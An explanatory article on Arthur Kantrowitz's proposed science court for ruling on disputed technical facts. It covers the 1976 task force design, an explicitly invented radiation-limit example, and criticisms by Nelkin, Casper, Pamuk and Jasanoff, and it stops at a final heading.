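# The Science Court: Arthur Kantrowitz's Proposal for Judging Disputed Technical Facts

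## Expert disagreement in public decisions and Kantrowitz's 1967 proposal

A science court is a public hearing in which scientists on opposite sides of a technical dispute argue before a panel of other scientists, who rule on the disputed facts and leave policy decisions to elected officials and the public. The American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed the idea in 1967, and in 1976 a presidential task force he chaired designed a test version. The government never ran the test, but Kantrowitz and a few colleagues later held similar small hearings at universities.

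Kantrowitz called his invention the Institution for Scientific Judgment. Mazur (1993), a sociologist who sat on the task force, writes in the memoir *The Science Court* that the science journalist Daniel Greenberg probably coined the name "science court" in a snide article of February 1976. That name is slightly misleading, because the panel would have had no power to order anyone to do anything and would have produced only a written report.

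Kantrowitz (1913–2008) came to the subject from engineering. He studied physics at Columbia University, worked on supersonic airflow for the government's aeronautics agency during the Second World War, and began teaching at Cornell in 1946. Kennedy (2012), in *Arthur R. Kantrowitz*, writes that the chairman of the Avco Corporation complained to Kantrowitz at a cocktail party in 1954 that missile designers could not reproduce in a laboratory the heat a warhead meets as it re-enters the atmosphere. Kantrowitz's students were already reaching higher temperatures in shock tubes, devices that send a violent pulse of hot gas down a pipe. The Air Force paid for a six-month crash programme, and Avco founded the Avco Everett Research Laboratory to carry it out. Kantrowitz ran the laboratory until 1978, when he reached the company's retirement age and moved to Dartmouth College. Under him, it also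 worked on high-power lasers, an experimental type of electric generator and, as Lin and Teare (2009) record in *Arthur Robert Kantrowitz*, a balloon pump that doctors still use to treat heart failure.

So Kantrowitz was hardly neutral in arguments about technology. According to T. A. Heppenheimer's *Mr. Nose Cone and the Weapon of Openness*, published in Reason, he watched the environmental and antimilitary movements with concern in the 1970s, thought they spread exaggerated fears, and spoke of a "time of timidity". He published the first version of his proposal before most of those arguments had begun, and its rules do not favour either side, which counts against the reasonable suspicion that he wanted a court in order to win them.

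### Nobel laureates on both sides

American scientists came out of the Second World War with great prestige and direct access to government. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk describes Kantrowitz's proposal as an attempt to deal with the public confusion caused by scientists' disagreements with one another (*Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts*, Undark, 2022).

The most visible cases involved nuclear power. Mazur recalls that during Ford's presidency the *New York Times* carried an advertisement listing hundreds of scientists who opposed nuclear power and, on another day, one listing hundreds in favour. The physicist Hans Bethe, a friend of Kantrowitz, told *Reason* about a congressional hearing where he defended the safety of nuclear plants with the backing of eight Nobel Prize winners, while Henry Kendall of MIT attacked it with the backing of eight others. Bethe said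 there must be "a better way."

A member of Congress could learn almost nothing about reactors from two lists of signatures. The lists did not show whether the signatories disagreed about the chance of an accident, about the harm done by small doses of radiation, or only about how much risk cheap electricity is worth. Mazur had compared the dispute over nuclear power with the older one over adding fluoride to drinking water, and he found that the experts in both talked past each other and used rhetoric that hid what they disagreed about.

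The supersonic transport, a planned American airliner that would fly faster than sound, raised a different problem because the public could not see the expert advice. The White House kept secret a report on the project by a panel under the physicist Richard Garwin. President Nixon explained in 1970 that people who write reports for a president expect confidentiality. Primack and von Hippel (1974), in *Toward an Open Advisory System*, objected that the secrecy had denied Congress and the public a comprehensive and authoritative study while it could still have been useful. When the dispute reached a federal appeals court, in *Soucie v. David*, the judges held that the government could withhold factual information only if it was "inextricably intertwined" with policy-making. They assumed that the facts in such a report can usually be separated from the policy, and Kantrowitz's proposal depends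 on the same assumption.

### Mixed decisions and advisory committees

Kantrowitz used the term "mixed decision" for a public decision that depends on both disputed scientific facts and moral or political choices. Garfield, in *Contemplating a Science Court*, gave the example of the missile defence that the Reagan administration wanted to build. Whether the system could work was a technical question, but a person who thought it could work might still believe, on political and moral grounds, that the country ought not to have it.

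Mixed decisions are harder because governments often cannot wait for scientists to agree. In the speech *Can Government Deal with Science?*, Martin (1979), a law professor who wanted the science court tested, gives the example of a food additive that may cause cancer. If the regulator delays, more people may fall ill, and the businesses that make or use the additive face more disruption. Scientists can keep a hypothesis provisional for as long as they like, but the regulator needs an answer by some date, and a tolerable answer on time may be more useful than a better one later.

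Governments usually got that answer from an advisory committee, whose expert members met mostly in private and agreed on a report. Kantrowitz rejected this method. According to the summary of his 1967 article in Jurs's *Science Court* (2010), he complained that committee members often arrived with their minds made up and that nobody held them publicly to account.

Primack and von Hippel documented much the same faults, though they did not discuss Kantrowitz. The National Research Council, part of the National Academies, ran about 800 expert committees for the government, with about 8,000 members. An academy committee that studied how advisers were found reported that organisers telephoned established colleagues for names, and admitted that this kept turning up "the same old faces". Organisers also tended to leave out anybody who had taken a strong public stand, because such people seemed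 unlikely to join a consensus. This rule was unfair because it mostly removed critics of existing policy, who have to speak loudly to get a hearing, while supporters can stay quiet and still look moderate.

Primack and von Hippel wanted more openness, including published reports, meetings the public could attend, and wider searches for members. Congress had moved in that direction in 1972 with the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Kantrowitz also wanted published findings, but openness alone would not have met his objection, because a committee that meets in public can still mix its members' politics into its account of the facts. In *The Separation of Facts and Values* (1995), he was still asking of the government's science advisory boards, "Whose values will they represent?" He added that the National Academy of Sciences had a conflict of interest, because it supplied facts to the officials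 who paid for research while its president called raising that money his most important activity.

### The three rules of 1967

Kantrowitz took his alternative to Congress first. Field (2000), in *Pursuing Transparency through Science Courts*, dates the testimony to 16 March 1967, and *Science* published an article version that year as "Proposal for an Institution for Scientific Judgment". He stated a modest aim, to raise the "presumptive validity" of the scientific input to a decision, meaning that officials could reasonably act on it until someone showed it was wrong. Jurs finds three rules in the article.

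The first part of the proposal was to separate the scientific question from the political one. The institution would rule on matters of fact and offer no opinion on policy. Kantrowitz later argued that someone who both states the facts and decides what to do has a motive to shade the facts until the decision looks inevitable, especially when the audience has no first-hand knowledge. He conceded in his 1995 essay that choosing to separate facts from values is itself a value judgment. He thought people could separate them better if they tried, which is a weaker claim than many of his critics attributed to him.

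The second rule was to separate the judge from the advocate. Scientists who have spent years defending a position know it best, but their commitment makes them unsuitable to rule on it. On an advisory committee, the same people argue in the meeting and then write the conclusions. Committee organisers wanted to keep committed scientists out, but Kantrowitz wanted them to argue the case and somebody else to rule on it.

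Under the third rule, the institution would publish its findings, so others could use them or the reasoning behind them when a similar question came up. Publication would also put some pressure on the judges, because other scientists could attack a bad ruling.

The article drew little attention. Kantrowitz published a fuller version eight years later, and in the meantime two other writers worked on parts of the same problem.

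### Questions that science cannot settle

In 1972 Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, published an essay called "Science and Trans-Science". He used "trans-science" for questions that can be put in scientific language but that science cannot answer. His best-known example concerned small doses of radiation. Experiments had suggested that a dose of 30 rems of X-rays doubles the mutation rate in mice. If the effect shrinks in proportion to the dose, then 150 millirems, one two-hundredth as much, should raise the rate by half of one per cent. Weinberg estimated that an experiment to check this directly, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, would need about eight billion mice, far too many to be practical.

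Jurs treats trans-science as the moral and political part of an issue. Weinberg did include moral questions, but his term also covers factual questions that science cannot answer, such as the one about the mice. Kantrowitz's first rule of 1967 would send that question to the scientist-judges, and an honest panel could only report that it did not know.

Somebody still has to decide whether to license the reactor, and the burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. If critics must prove that a plant is dangerous, an inconclusive finding means that it opens, but if the operator must prove that it is safe, the same finding keeps it shut. Courts also vary how much proof they demand, from a preponderance of the evidence up to proof beyond reasonable doubt, and Field points out that each step up makes the status quo harder to overturn. He cites the US Supreme Court's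 *Industrial Union* decision as an example of a lenient rule. It allowed a regulator to use cautious assumptions about substances that might cause cancer, and so to err towards too much protection.

Martin argues that deciding how to act under uncertainty is a policy choice, and that it can go unnoticed in scientific work. An analyst building a mathematical model has to assign values to quantities that nobody has measured. Choosing cautious or optimistic values is already such a policy choice, so Martin wanted any fact-finding body to identify these assumptions and show how they affect the answer.

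Kantrowitz himself leaned toward allowing trials. In the 1995 essay he wrote that hopes lead people to try things, and the trials show which hopes were false. Fears lead to restrictions, which often prevent the tests that would show them to be groundless, so untested fears accumulate. This argument is reasonable for a new drug or a new engine, where a failed trial does limited damage, but much weaker where the trial itself could do the harm that people fear. In both cases it concerns who should carry the burden of proof, a question that Kantrowitz's own first rule would have required the judges to leave to others.

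### Mazur's version and the additions of 1975

Weinberg proposed an adversary procedure for trans-scientific questions, those that science could not settle. In this kind of hearing, each side presents its own case and questions the other's before a neutral decision-maker, as in an American trial. Kantrowitz later adopted the method for strictly scientific questions instead.

Mazur reached nearly the same design without having heard of Kantrowitz. In a 1973 article on disputes between experts, which his memoir quotes at length, he proposed that the disagreeing experts confront each other before judges who were scientifically competent but not specialists in the disputed field. The judges might say whether a given dose of radiation would cause a certain number of cancer cases, but not how many cases a society should accept in return for a given amount of electricity. They might find one or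 both adversaries wrong, or find that the difference was legitimate because it rested on "irreducible ambiguity", in which case they could say whether further research would reduce it. If the evidence remained inconclusive, policy-makers would have to go ahead knowing that. His design therefore allowed for Weinberg's unanswerable questions and left policy-makers to set the burden of proof.

Mazur sent the article to Bethe, who told him about Kantrowitz. In 1974 Mazur and W. Henry Lambright, a colleague at Syracuse University, circulated a proposal to test the procedure. Mazur also contacted Kantrowitz and learned that Kantrowitz had clearly proposed the idea first. Kantrowitz then worked Mazur's ideas into his own plan.

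The revised plan appeared in *American Scientist* in 1975. Jurs identifies two additions to the three rules. One was cross-examination, which let the advocate for each side question the other directly and expose the weak points in its case. Kantrowitz later proposed a general norm that scientists who address the public or officials on policy should be ready to answer expert opponents in public. He also expected cross-examination to protect the court's reputation. According to *Advisory group recommends test of science court* (*Physics Today*, 1976), he thought that critics could not dismiss the court as one more panel with an "establishment" bias if their own advocates had contested every claim in it.

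It was odd for Kantrowitz to borrow adversarial questioning from the courts. A year before his original proposal, the legal scholar Harold Korn had reviewed how American courts handled technical evidence and counted the adversarial presentation of expert witnesses among their weaknesses. In an ordinary trial, a judge or jury without scientific training has to choose between two experts. Kantrowitz's answer, in effect, was to keep the questioning but have scientists as the judges.

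The other addition was a standing bench. Kantrowitz now wrote that the judge's role called for a body of "distinguished people" who would make scientific judgment their vocation. Jurs observes that this changed the proposal from an improved temporary committee into a permanent court. Mazur argued strongly for an experiment with the procedure but remained agnostic about the value of a permanent institution.

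## How the 1976 design was meant to work, and the case for it

Kantrowitz took his revised plan to the Ford administration. Mazur, who calls him the most effective and best-connected entrepreneur he has known, recalls that Kantrowitz got officials to set up a task force to find out whether a science court could work. Kantrowitz chaired it, and most of the other members were prominent academics and government officials. He also arranged a seat for Mazur, the only member none of the others had heard of.

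In August 1976 the task force published its plan in *Science* as a four-page article, "The Science Court Experiment: An Interim Report". Kantrowitz and Mazur had drafted most of it, and the journal's editor, Philip Abelson, printed it without peer review. The task force only sketched many of the steps because it expected to work out the details in a series of trial cases on important policy issues.

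The members wrote that they had "no illusions that this procedure will arrive at the truth," which they described as elusive and tending to change from year to year. They hoped to give officials a "defensible" and "credible" technical basis for urgent decisions. A year later, in *The Proposed "Science Court"*, Martin (1977) compared models for such a court, chose Kantrowitz's as the best, and defended it while suggesting refinements.

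### Setting up a case

The task force wanted the organisers to start by picking an issue on which the government already had a decision to make. Kantrowitz thought the procedure would suit specific but large-scale questions, such as whether the supersonic transport would harm the ozone layer. "Is nuclear power safe?" would have been a poor choice, because nobody can answer it without first deciding how much risk counts as safe. So the plan included a separate step for turning a broad issue into factual questions.

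Field thinks the court would be more useful to an agency writing a general rule than to one judging a single case. Deciding whether one reactor may operate requires facts about particular events and parties, but deciding whether to license that type of reactor at all requires general facts, which scientists are better placed to supply.

The task force wanted an independent source to fund the first case, and suggested a grant from the National Science Foundation, the federal agency that pays for much American basic research. Neither the companies affected by a decision nor their opponents would then have paid for the judges.

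The organisers would next choose the case managers, the task force's term for the experts who argue each side. They could pick scientists already involved in the dispute, or invite interested groups to submit proposals and choose among them by methods that, in the words Jurs quotes, were "similar to those used in selecting contractors for other purposes". A group that wanted to argue that a food additive causes cancer, for example, would have bid for the job much as an engineering firm bids to build a bridge.

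The task force wanted real opponents in these roles because they know the evidence and have a reason to look for flaws in the other side's. But the organisers' choice of opponents would have mattered, since critics of a technology often disagree about why it is dangerous. A panel that heard only one of them might rule against a weak argument without hearing a stronger one.

At least three judges would hear each dispute, all of them "established experts in areas adjacent to the dispute". The task force excluded researchers who worked on the disputed question itself and anyone with a bias that might predispose them to one side. In a dispute over radiation and cancer, for example, the organisers might choose a statistician and a biologist who studies cancer-causing chemicals. Jurs explains that Kantrowitz wanted people from neighbouring fields because they were less likely to have already formed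 an opinion. They would still understand the evidence without the course in basic science that an ordinary judge or jury would need for each new case.

A referee would keep the hearing to its rules but would not decide the facts. The task force proposed "a scientist advised by legal counsel" for this role, so that scientists would keep full responsibility for the procedure. Field points out that the judge keeps order in an American trial, and that panels with a separate chairman are more typical of arbitration, in which two parties take their dispute to a private panel. He has long regarded the science court as closer to arbitration than to a court, partly for this reason and partly because the task force planned a new panel for each case. Kantrowitz had wanted a permanent body of judges a year earlier, so the 1976 design was more cautious.

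### From statements to findings

Each case manager would then write down the factual statements that supported his or her side. The judges would check that the statements contained no value preferences. They would reject "the dose is unacceptably high" but allow "the dose is twice what people receive from natural sources", even if it was false. Each side would then say which of the other's statements it accepted, and the hearing would deal only with the rest.

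Mazur thinks this exchange was the task force's most important addition to the earlier designs. Even if the hearing went badly, officials would still have a list of relevant facts that both sides accepted. The newspaper petitions for and against nuclear power had never given them such a list.

Such statements are hard to write. Mazur (1981) warns against assuming that experts in a public dispute distort the facts on purpose, though he thinks some do. He thinks a more common problem is that people under attack word their claims so that nobody can clearly refute them, especially when they have few resources and are opposing an established position. If both sides do this, a layman can hardly work out who is claiming what, though Mazur expected scientist-judges to find it easier. By then he had tried the exchange himself at Syracuse University, in a dispute over high-voltage power lines. The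 first list of claims came back with the complaint that they were vague and untestable. The critics of the power lines rewrote it, and their opponents generally found the new version much better.

The case managers would present their evidence on the statements still in dispute in public and question each other. The task force wanted each to have the right "to cross-examine completely the positions taken by his adversary". Field finds it unclear exactly what this meant, and he thinks most scientists would dread it. He also notes that trial-style questioning can make government hearings much longer. One federal hearing on whether peanut butter should contain 87.5 or 90 per cent peanuts lasted more than ten years and produced over 7,700 pages of transcript.

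In his 1979 speech Martin described a much looser procedure. Questions could be spoken or written, the rules would be informal, and the referee would stop anybody who badgered a witness. He wanted to keep the requirement that both sides address the same issues in the same terms, and that each explain why it thinks they disagree. A hearing on this model might take days or weeks, though nobody had tried one when the task force published its plan.

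The judges would end by publishing a report with three parts:

- the statements that neither side contested;
- the contested statements, with the judges' ruling on each;
- the points on which the judges could make no finding because nobody knew enough.

They could also suggest research that might settle the open points.

The judges could not recommend a policy. In Martin's example, a science court could say whether the artificial sweetener saccharin causes cancer in humans, how often and under what circumstances, but not whether shops should sell it. Its decisions would not have been binding either. They would only have been advice to Congress and the president, according to Persuasion's *What Happens When the Scientists Disagree?*, which argues for reviving the idea in a less elitist form.

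Martin wrote in his 1977 article that any conclusion of the court would also be valid only until new evidence arose. In the speech, he gave the example of Newton's physics. Kant is said to have believed that pure reason could prove it, but Einstein's work later showed that it was only a very good approximation.

### An invented case: radiation limits

Martin's 1977 article included an imagined case history to show how all this would fit together. The case that follows is a different one, and its people, numbers and findings are also made up. It takes up the question Mazur used in 1973, whether a given dose of radiation would cause a given number of cancers.

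A federal agency is drafting a rule on how much radioactive material nuclear power plants may release. Under the draft, the two million people who live near the plants could each receive an extra 5 millirems (0.005 rem) a year. The power companies call the limit harmless, and a group of physicians says it will cause a cancer epidemic. The agency asks for a science court, and the National Science Foundation pays for it.

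The organisers begin by replacing the question "Is the limit safe?" with the factual question "If all two million people received the full 5 millirems every year for thirty years, how many more would die of cancer?" They choose a case manager from each side, and then a statistician, a toxicologist and a physicist as judges. They drop a geneticist from the list because she once signed a newspaper advertisement against nuclear power.

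The physicians' case manager submits the statement that the releases "will cause a cancer epidemic". The companies' case manager objects that nobody can test this without a number, so she changes it to sixty extra deaths in thirty years. He first states that the dose is "negligible", but the judges strike this out because whether a harm is small enough to neglect is a question of values. He replaces it with the statement that no study has found extra cancers among people who received less than 10 rems. She agrees to accept this if he accepts her statement that no study has been large enough to find them, and he does.

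They also turn out to agree on the dose and the size of the population, and that about 3,500 of these two million people die of cancer in an ordinary year. Both accept that among people who received large doses, above 100 rems, there were 200 extra cancer deaths for every million person-rems. A person-rem is one rem received by one person.

Two million people each receive 0.005 rem a year, which totals 10,000 person-rems a year, or 300,000 over thirty years. At 200 deaths per million person-rems, that gives the sixty deaths. The companies' case manager accepts the arithmetic but denies that a rate found at 100 rems also holds at a few thousandths of a rem. He thinks the body repairs such slight damage, so he estimates zero deaths.

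The second disagreement concerns milk. The physicians' case manager says that radioactive iodine settles on grass, that cows concentrate it in their milk, and that children who drink milk from nearby farms receive 50 millirems a year. The companies' case manager answers that his milk samples imply a dose of only 5 millirems. When she asks at the hearing where he collected them, he says at large dairies, which mix milk from a whole county. She has measurements from the farms themselves. He asks her how many children drink milk straight from those farms, and she says about 4,000.

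The judges rule for her on the milk. The extra 45 millirems for each of 4,000 children adds 180 person-rems a year, less than 2 per cent of the total. If harm is proportional to dose, this means about one more death in thirty years. But officials now know that these children receive ten times the dose of everybody else and that the companies' sampling could not have detected it.

The judges make no ruling on small doses. They report that these would cause between zero and about sixty-one extra cancer deaths, depending on whether harm is proportional to dose, and that existing evidence is not enough to show which end of the range is nearer the truth. About 105,000 of the two million people would die of cancer over thirty years anyway, and chance alone could easily move that figure by 300 in either direction, so sixty extra deaths would be impossible to see in the records. The judges suggest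 a long study of workers whose employers have measured their doses.

The agency still has to decide whether to adopt the limit, tighten it, or keep it and make the companies test milk on nearby farms. If the head of the agency adopts the limit, she has to say that cheap electricity is worth a possible sixty deaths. If she tightens it, she has to defend spending money to prevent deaths that may never happen. The report leaves the biggest disagreement open, but it shows her how large that disagreement is and identifies a problem with milk that she can act on at once.

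A sceptic could object that the organisers had already made some value judgements, for instance by counting deaths but not illnesses. Whether a factual inquiry can exclude such judgements became one of the main disputes over the science court.

### What supporters expected of it

Kantrowitz thought scientists were more careful with one another than with the public. Authors in a seminar or a journal expect colleagues to look for mistakes, so they have good reason to mention the awkward results along with the good ones. Someone who makes the same claim on television may never face anyone who could spot a mistake in it.

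His remedy was the rule of public answerability, which he stated in full in 1993 and wanted scientists themselves to enforce. Those who speak on policy should "stand ready to publicly answer questions" from both expert adversaries and the public. According to *Reason*, in 1980 he imagined Henry Kendall, the critic of nuclear power, and Norman Rasmussen, the engineer who had directed the government's study of reactor accidents, cross-examining each other in public. Each would know that the other meant to examine every assertion thoroughly. Kantrowitz thought the result would be "the same care and candor that scientists use in communicating with each other".

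Kantrowitz titled his 1993 essay *Elitism vs. Checks and Balances in Communicating Scientific Information to the Public*. In American government, checks and balances let the branches restrain one another, so the system does not rely on good people being in charge of any of them. The rule of public answerability works in a similar way. A scientist who has defended a position for twenty years is unlikely to be neutral about it. Kantrowitz did not ask for neutrality, only that somebody with the knowledge and motive to find errors get the chance to look for them. With an advisory committee, by contrast, the public has to trust whoever picked the members.

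This rule seems to me the best argument for the science court, and it is useful even without one, since any television producer or congressional committee could apply it. But a scientist who refuses to face an opponent seems to risk little more than embarrassment. The rule would also be harder on a lone critic than on a company scientist with a staff to prepare the answers.

The supporters also wanted to limit what experts could do with their authority. The task force cited Pascal, who defined tyranny as the extension of authority beyond competence, and said the court would oppose attempts to impose scientific advisers' values on other people. An adviser who calls a risk "acceptable" is imposing values. In Martin's example, scientists can say how great a risk of cancer smoking creates, but they are no better qualified than anyone else to say whether the risk is worth taking.

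Politicians had their own reasons to like the confusion. Field writes that officials rarely want to be openly responsible for putting a price on other people's lives, and prefer to say that science or procedure forced the decision. Kantrowitz complained that science was used as a "smokescreen" in this way. Once a separate body had published the facts and the points nobody could settle, an official would have to give other reasons for the choice. The head of the invented agency could not say that science required her limit, because anybody could read in the report that the evidence was consistent with zero deaths or sixty.

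Field gives an example of how unwelcome openness can be. In 1997 a federal appeals court decided that the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires public meetings, applied to National Academy of Sciences committees that advise government agencies. Congress passed a bill to exempt them four days after a member introduced it, and President Clinton signed it the following month. The committees may have had nothing to hide, and their members may simply have expected to talk more freely in private. But the episode suggests that Kantrowitz was right to think that neither officials nor scientists would open up the process unless somebody pushed them.

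Martin admits that most people know courtrooms from television for their histrionics, but he defends looking to them for better science. He argues that the worst faults of legal fact-finding come from the history and politics of the legal system, so the designers of a new institution could avoid them. He also argues that courts are good at giving policy-makers something they badly need, an answer that is reasonably reliable and final for the dispute in hand. He was tired of reading two learned discussions of the same issue that reached opposite conclusions and never addressed each other's arguments. Cross-examination would at least make the two sides answer each other, though supporters and critics disagreed about whether it would bring out the truth.

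Martin also argued that a fact-finding body should give its best guess and say how reliable that guess is, which he called the "quantification of ignorance". This is a good test of any version of the science court, because a panel that felt pressure to produce a clear verdict might have ruled for one side on small doses of radiation and concealed how uncertain the answer was, which officials most needed to know.

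### Support for an experiment only

Still, the more careful supporters made only modest requests. In a 1977 article, Martin discussed both the dangers and the attractions of a science court and concluded that an experiment was justified, if only to see how the court performed in practice.

Two years later, Martin doubted that a grand new institution was the right aim. He said in the speech that the science court might be so grandiose that it suited only a few problems of great national significance, and that convening one over a few thousand dollars in NASA's budget would be absurd. He proposed that a temporary group write general guidelines for settling factual disputes, and that a permanent group then help each agency adapt them to its own work. He thought officials would be more willing to improve their existing methods than to accept a new body that reduced their authority. He understood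 that Kantrowitz had also begun to emphasize the procedure over the institution.

Mazur supported a trial run of the science court but never committed himself to a permanent one. He writes that he and Kantrowitz differed "more in fervor than substance". Kantrowitz always seemed to him more certain that a science court would work and that the country should have one. In 1993, when no full trial run had been held, Mazur still thought nobody knew whether a science court would work as its designers intended.

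## The case against expert judges, and the case for negotiation

Some critics thought that even an experiment would do harm. Barry Commoner, a biologist and environmental campaigner who chaired the Scientists' Institute for Public Information, called the plan "a very serious attempt to reintroduce authoritarianism in science," according to Jurs. Dorothy Nelkin, a sociologist, and Barry Casper, a physicist, also thought it would give a few experts too much influence over decisions that belonged to everybody. Later critics wanted independent scientists to negotiate an account of the evidence with officials and interested groups instead of ruling on it.

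### Could anybody contradict the court?

Scientists normally argue by publishing and criticizing each other's work, with no official body to decide who is right. An unknown scientist with good data can eventually overturn a famous one's claims. A science court would instead announce its ruling on a particular day with the government's backing. When the task force presented its plan at a public meeting in September 1976, critics asked whether less prominent scientists could challenge such a ruling. Others brought up George Orwell's *1984* and the Church's censorship of Galileo.

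Mazur thinks the name "science court" caused much of this trouble. The *New York Times* illustrated the idea with a cartoon of laboratory instruments in judges' robes, and critics soon wrote about a "supreme court" of science. The comparison with Galileo is unfair, because the Church could punish him, while Kantrowitz's judges could only publish advice. Kantrowitz saw the history differently from his critics. He wrote that science won its independence in the Renaissance, when it became possible to state facts that were uncomfortable for "arbiters of values," and had since lost it to the officials who paid for research.

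Still, a ruling could do damage even if the court had no power to punish. Some critics Jurs surveys feared that researchers who held a minority view would lose their funding. If a panel ruled that small doses of radiation are harmless, grant reviewers might cite the ruling when they turned down a long study of nuclear workers that could have shown the panel was wrong. The judges would be free to suggest research on open questions, but that would not help with a question they had answered wrongly.

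### Findings without their qualifications

Nelkin had a more ordinary fear that is harder to dismiss. She expected people to read the findings as definitive and miss the subtleties. In the invented case about radiation limits, the judges reported that the releases would cause between zero and about sixty-one extra deaths. A newspaper could announce that the plants might kill sixty-one people, and the power companies could advertise that the judges had found no proof of harm. Both statements would be true, but readers would not learn that nobody knows how many deaths, if any, the releases would cause.

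Kantrowitz answered that the findings would be provisional and the reasons public, so anyone could check a headline against the report. He wrote in 1995 that officials who must act before scientists agree should rely on "an interim statement of the facts" and should not treat the issue as closed. He thought the most important facts to publish were admissions of what science does not yet know.

This reply deals with what the judges would write, but Nelkin was worried about how others would use it. Kantrowitz himself gave her some support when he observed that people who favour a political decision acquire a vested interest in preserving it, which new knowledge may threaten. An agency that has based a rule on a finding is unlikely to look for reasons to doubt it. Setting a fixed date for reopening each finding would have answered her better than promising that findings were open to revision.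 But no procedure could satisfy Nelkin completely, because Kantrowitz wanted officials to rely on the findings, and they would sometimes rely on them too much.

Nelkin also doubted that anyone could find judges without a predisposition. Another critic, Richard Talbott, argued that the rules were contradictory, because anyone competent to understand a dispute has probably already formed a firm view of it and so could not serve. The task force proposed choosing judges from neighbouring fields. Jacoby (1993) notes in *Consensus Development at NIH* that the organisers would also have consulted scientific societies about the judges, and that the case managers would have examined the proposed names for prejudice. Each side could then object to a judge who leaned towards the other, but neither would have reason to object to a prejudice they shared, such as a belief that the country needed more electricity.

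### Who chooses the questions?

Casper objected to having judges at all. According to Jurs, he thought the task force had wrongly assumed that existing decision-makers could not weigh scientific facts in decisions that did not require a technical background. He argued that if the public took part in policy debates early enough, it would not need scientists to judge on its behalf. He thought a court confined to the facts was "just the reverse" of what the country needed.

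The invented radiation case illustrates his point. The agency asked how many people would die if the power companies released as much radiation as the draft rule allowed. By then the government had already accepted the plants. A family living near one might have wanted to know what an accident would do, or whether better-insulated houses would make the plant unnecessary, and even an excellent ruling on the agency's question would not have helped them with either.

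Under the task force's plan, as Jacoby describes it, people outside the agencies would choose the cases from topics that agencies proposed. The public had no formal part. *Which Scientist Do You Believe?* (Field, 1995) describes a 1994 conference on science courts and their alternatives, where the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette argued that fairness entitles the people whom a decision affects to a say in framing the issues.

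Kantrowitz replied that the court would leave policy alone. In a 1976 exchange of letters with him in *Physics Today*, Harlan Hurwitz of Wesleyan University wrote that every citizen has the right and the responsibility to decide great questions of public policy for himself, and that a scientific court should help him do so with a clear awareness of its limitations. Kantrowitz agreed, adding that the court's influence "will be destroyed" if it made value-laden statements.

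He was probably right about that, but a panel that makes no recommendations can still influence a decision by answering one question instead of another. Casper had found a real gap in the plan, though it would have been easy to fill, since nothing in Kantrowitz's rules prevented a public meeting on the questions before the case managers wrote their statements. Casper's bolder claim, that early participation would make the judges unnecessary, is more doubtful, because people who have chosen a good question still need an answer to it. In the radiation case, someone would still have had to decide whether milk samples from large dairies or from individual farms gave the better estimate of what children were drinking.

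The democratic objection has come back in a different form. Zeynep Pamuk told Undark that she found Kantrowitz's court "a fairly elitist institution." Her book, as quoted in *Judging the Science* in Issues in Science and Technology, calls the partnership between democracy and expertise "intrinsically unstable." The revived science court described in Persuasion would keep the hearing but replace the scientist-judges with non-expert citizens. Scientists would have to explain their findings to these jurors, which might expose moral assumptions hidden in their calculations, and citizens might feel less shut out of decisions that affect them.

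A citizen jury would answer Commoner's criticism and much of Casper's, because ordinary people would do the judging. It would also bring back the weakness that Korn found in ordinary trials, because the jurors would have no scientific training. Such a jury seems well suited to deciding which questions matter and how much caution a risk deserves, but less suited to deciding whether a statistical method is sound.

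### Jasanoff's argument for negotiation

Sheila Jasanoff, a Cornell professor of science policy and law, thought that more or better judges would not help. In *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (1993), she argued that the mistake was to set scientists against each other in front of a judge.

She began with the sociologists' claim that scientific knowledge is "socially constructed." In the version she used, data seldom support only one reading, and the scientists in a field settle on one through negotiation and compromise. Her argument required only that the science used in regulation be especially open to rival readings, not the radical form of the idea, in which nature hardly matters. A university physicist usually agrees with colleagues on what a good experiment looks like, but a regulator's evidence often comes from unpublished studies, has to be ready by a legal deadline, and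 cuts across several disciplines with different standards.

Two honest experts may disagree about method. Some toxicologists, for instance, compare dosed animals only with undosed animals from the same experiment, while others also use records of undosed animals from earlier experiments. Experts may also differ over which mistake is worse, a false positive (finding a harm that does not exist) or a false negative (missing one that does).

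In an adversary procedure, each side gains by exposing such choices in the other's work. Every study contains some, so both sides can succeed. The official must then choose between two weakened cases and will look biased either way. Jasanoff thought people who had settled the choices together would agree on an interpretation sooner and have less reason to attack it afterwards.

She sorted review procedures into four types, by who first assesses the risk and by whether the proceeding is informal, like lawmaking, or resembles a trial. She had a case of each type.

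| First assessment by | Informal process | Trial-type process |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scientists | Sulfites | Aspartame |
| Agency staff | Ozone | Alar |

She thought the bottom right-hand type corresponded most closely to a science court.

After doctors reported severe and sometimes fatal allergic reactions to sulfites, chemicals that keep food from discolouring, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hired a federation of biological societies to review the evidence. Most members of the federation's panel had already advised the FDA on sulfites. The panel first proposed warning labels, then held a public meeting where consumer groups, the food industry and scientists gave evidence. Afterwards it still thought sulfites were safe for most people but could harm a sensitive minority. However, it now thought labels would not protect those people everywhere, and it recommended banning some uses,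 notably on fresh produce in salad bars. The FDA followed the advice, and Jasanoff found no serious opposition to the partial ban.

The ozone case concerned the national limit on ozone, a common air pollutant. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviewed the limit in the late 1970s, its official advisers criticized the data and the arguments. The agency bypassed them and consulted a separate committee under a more sympathetic scientist, Carl Shy. The agency claimed that questions such as the meaning of "adverse health effect" were policy, which its advisers had no authority to review. An industry group sued. The court considered the failure to consult the official advisers serious, but not grounds for striking down the limit.

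At the next review the EPA's staff met the advisory committee at least twice, once about the scientific evidence and once about the reasons for the proposed limit. They also let the committee discuss the borderline questions, including what counts as an adverse effect and how to calculate the risk. The committee eventually supported the calculation method that had troubled its predecessors.

Growers used the chemical Alar to regulate plant growth. EPA staff concluded from animal tests that it posed a significant risk of cancer and should come off the market promptly. A panel of outside scientists judged that all of those tests were flawed and that the agency should not calculate a risk from them. The EPA felt it could only ask Uniroyal, the manufacturer, for more tests. Environmental groups sued to force action and lost on procedural grounds.

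When Uniroyal's own tests apparently confirmed the cancer finding, the agency looked foolish. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had meanwhile published its own estimate of the danger, which relied partly on studies that the panel had discredited. The estimate got national attention, consumers became alarmed, and Uniroyal withdrew the product. In Jasanoff's account, the public trusted the campaigners over the EPA and its scientists.

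### How much four cases can show

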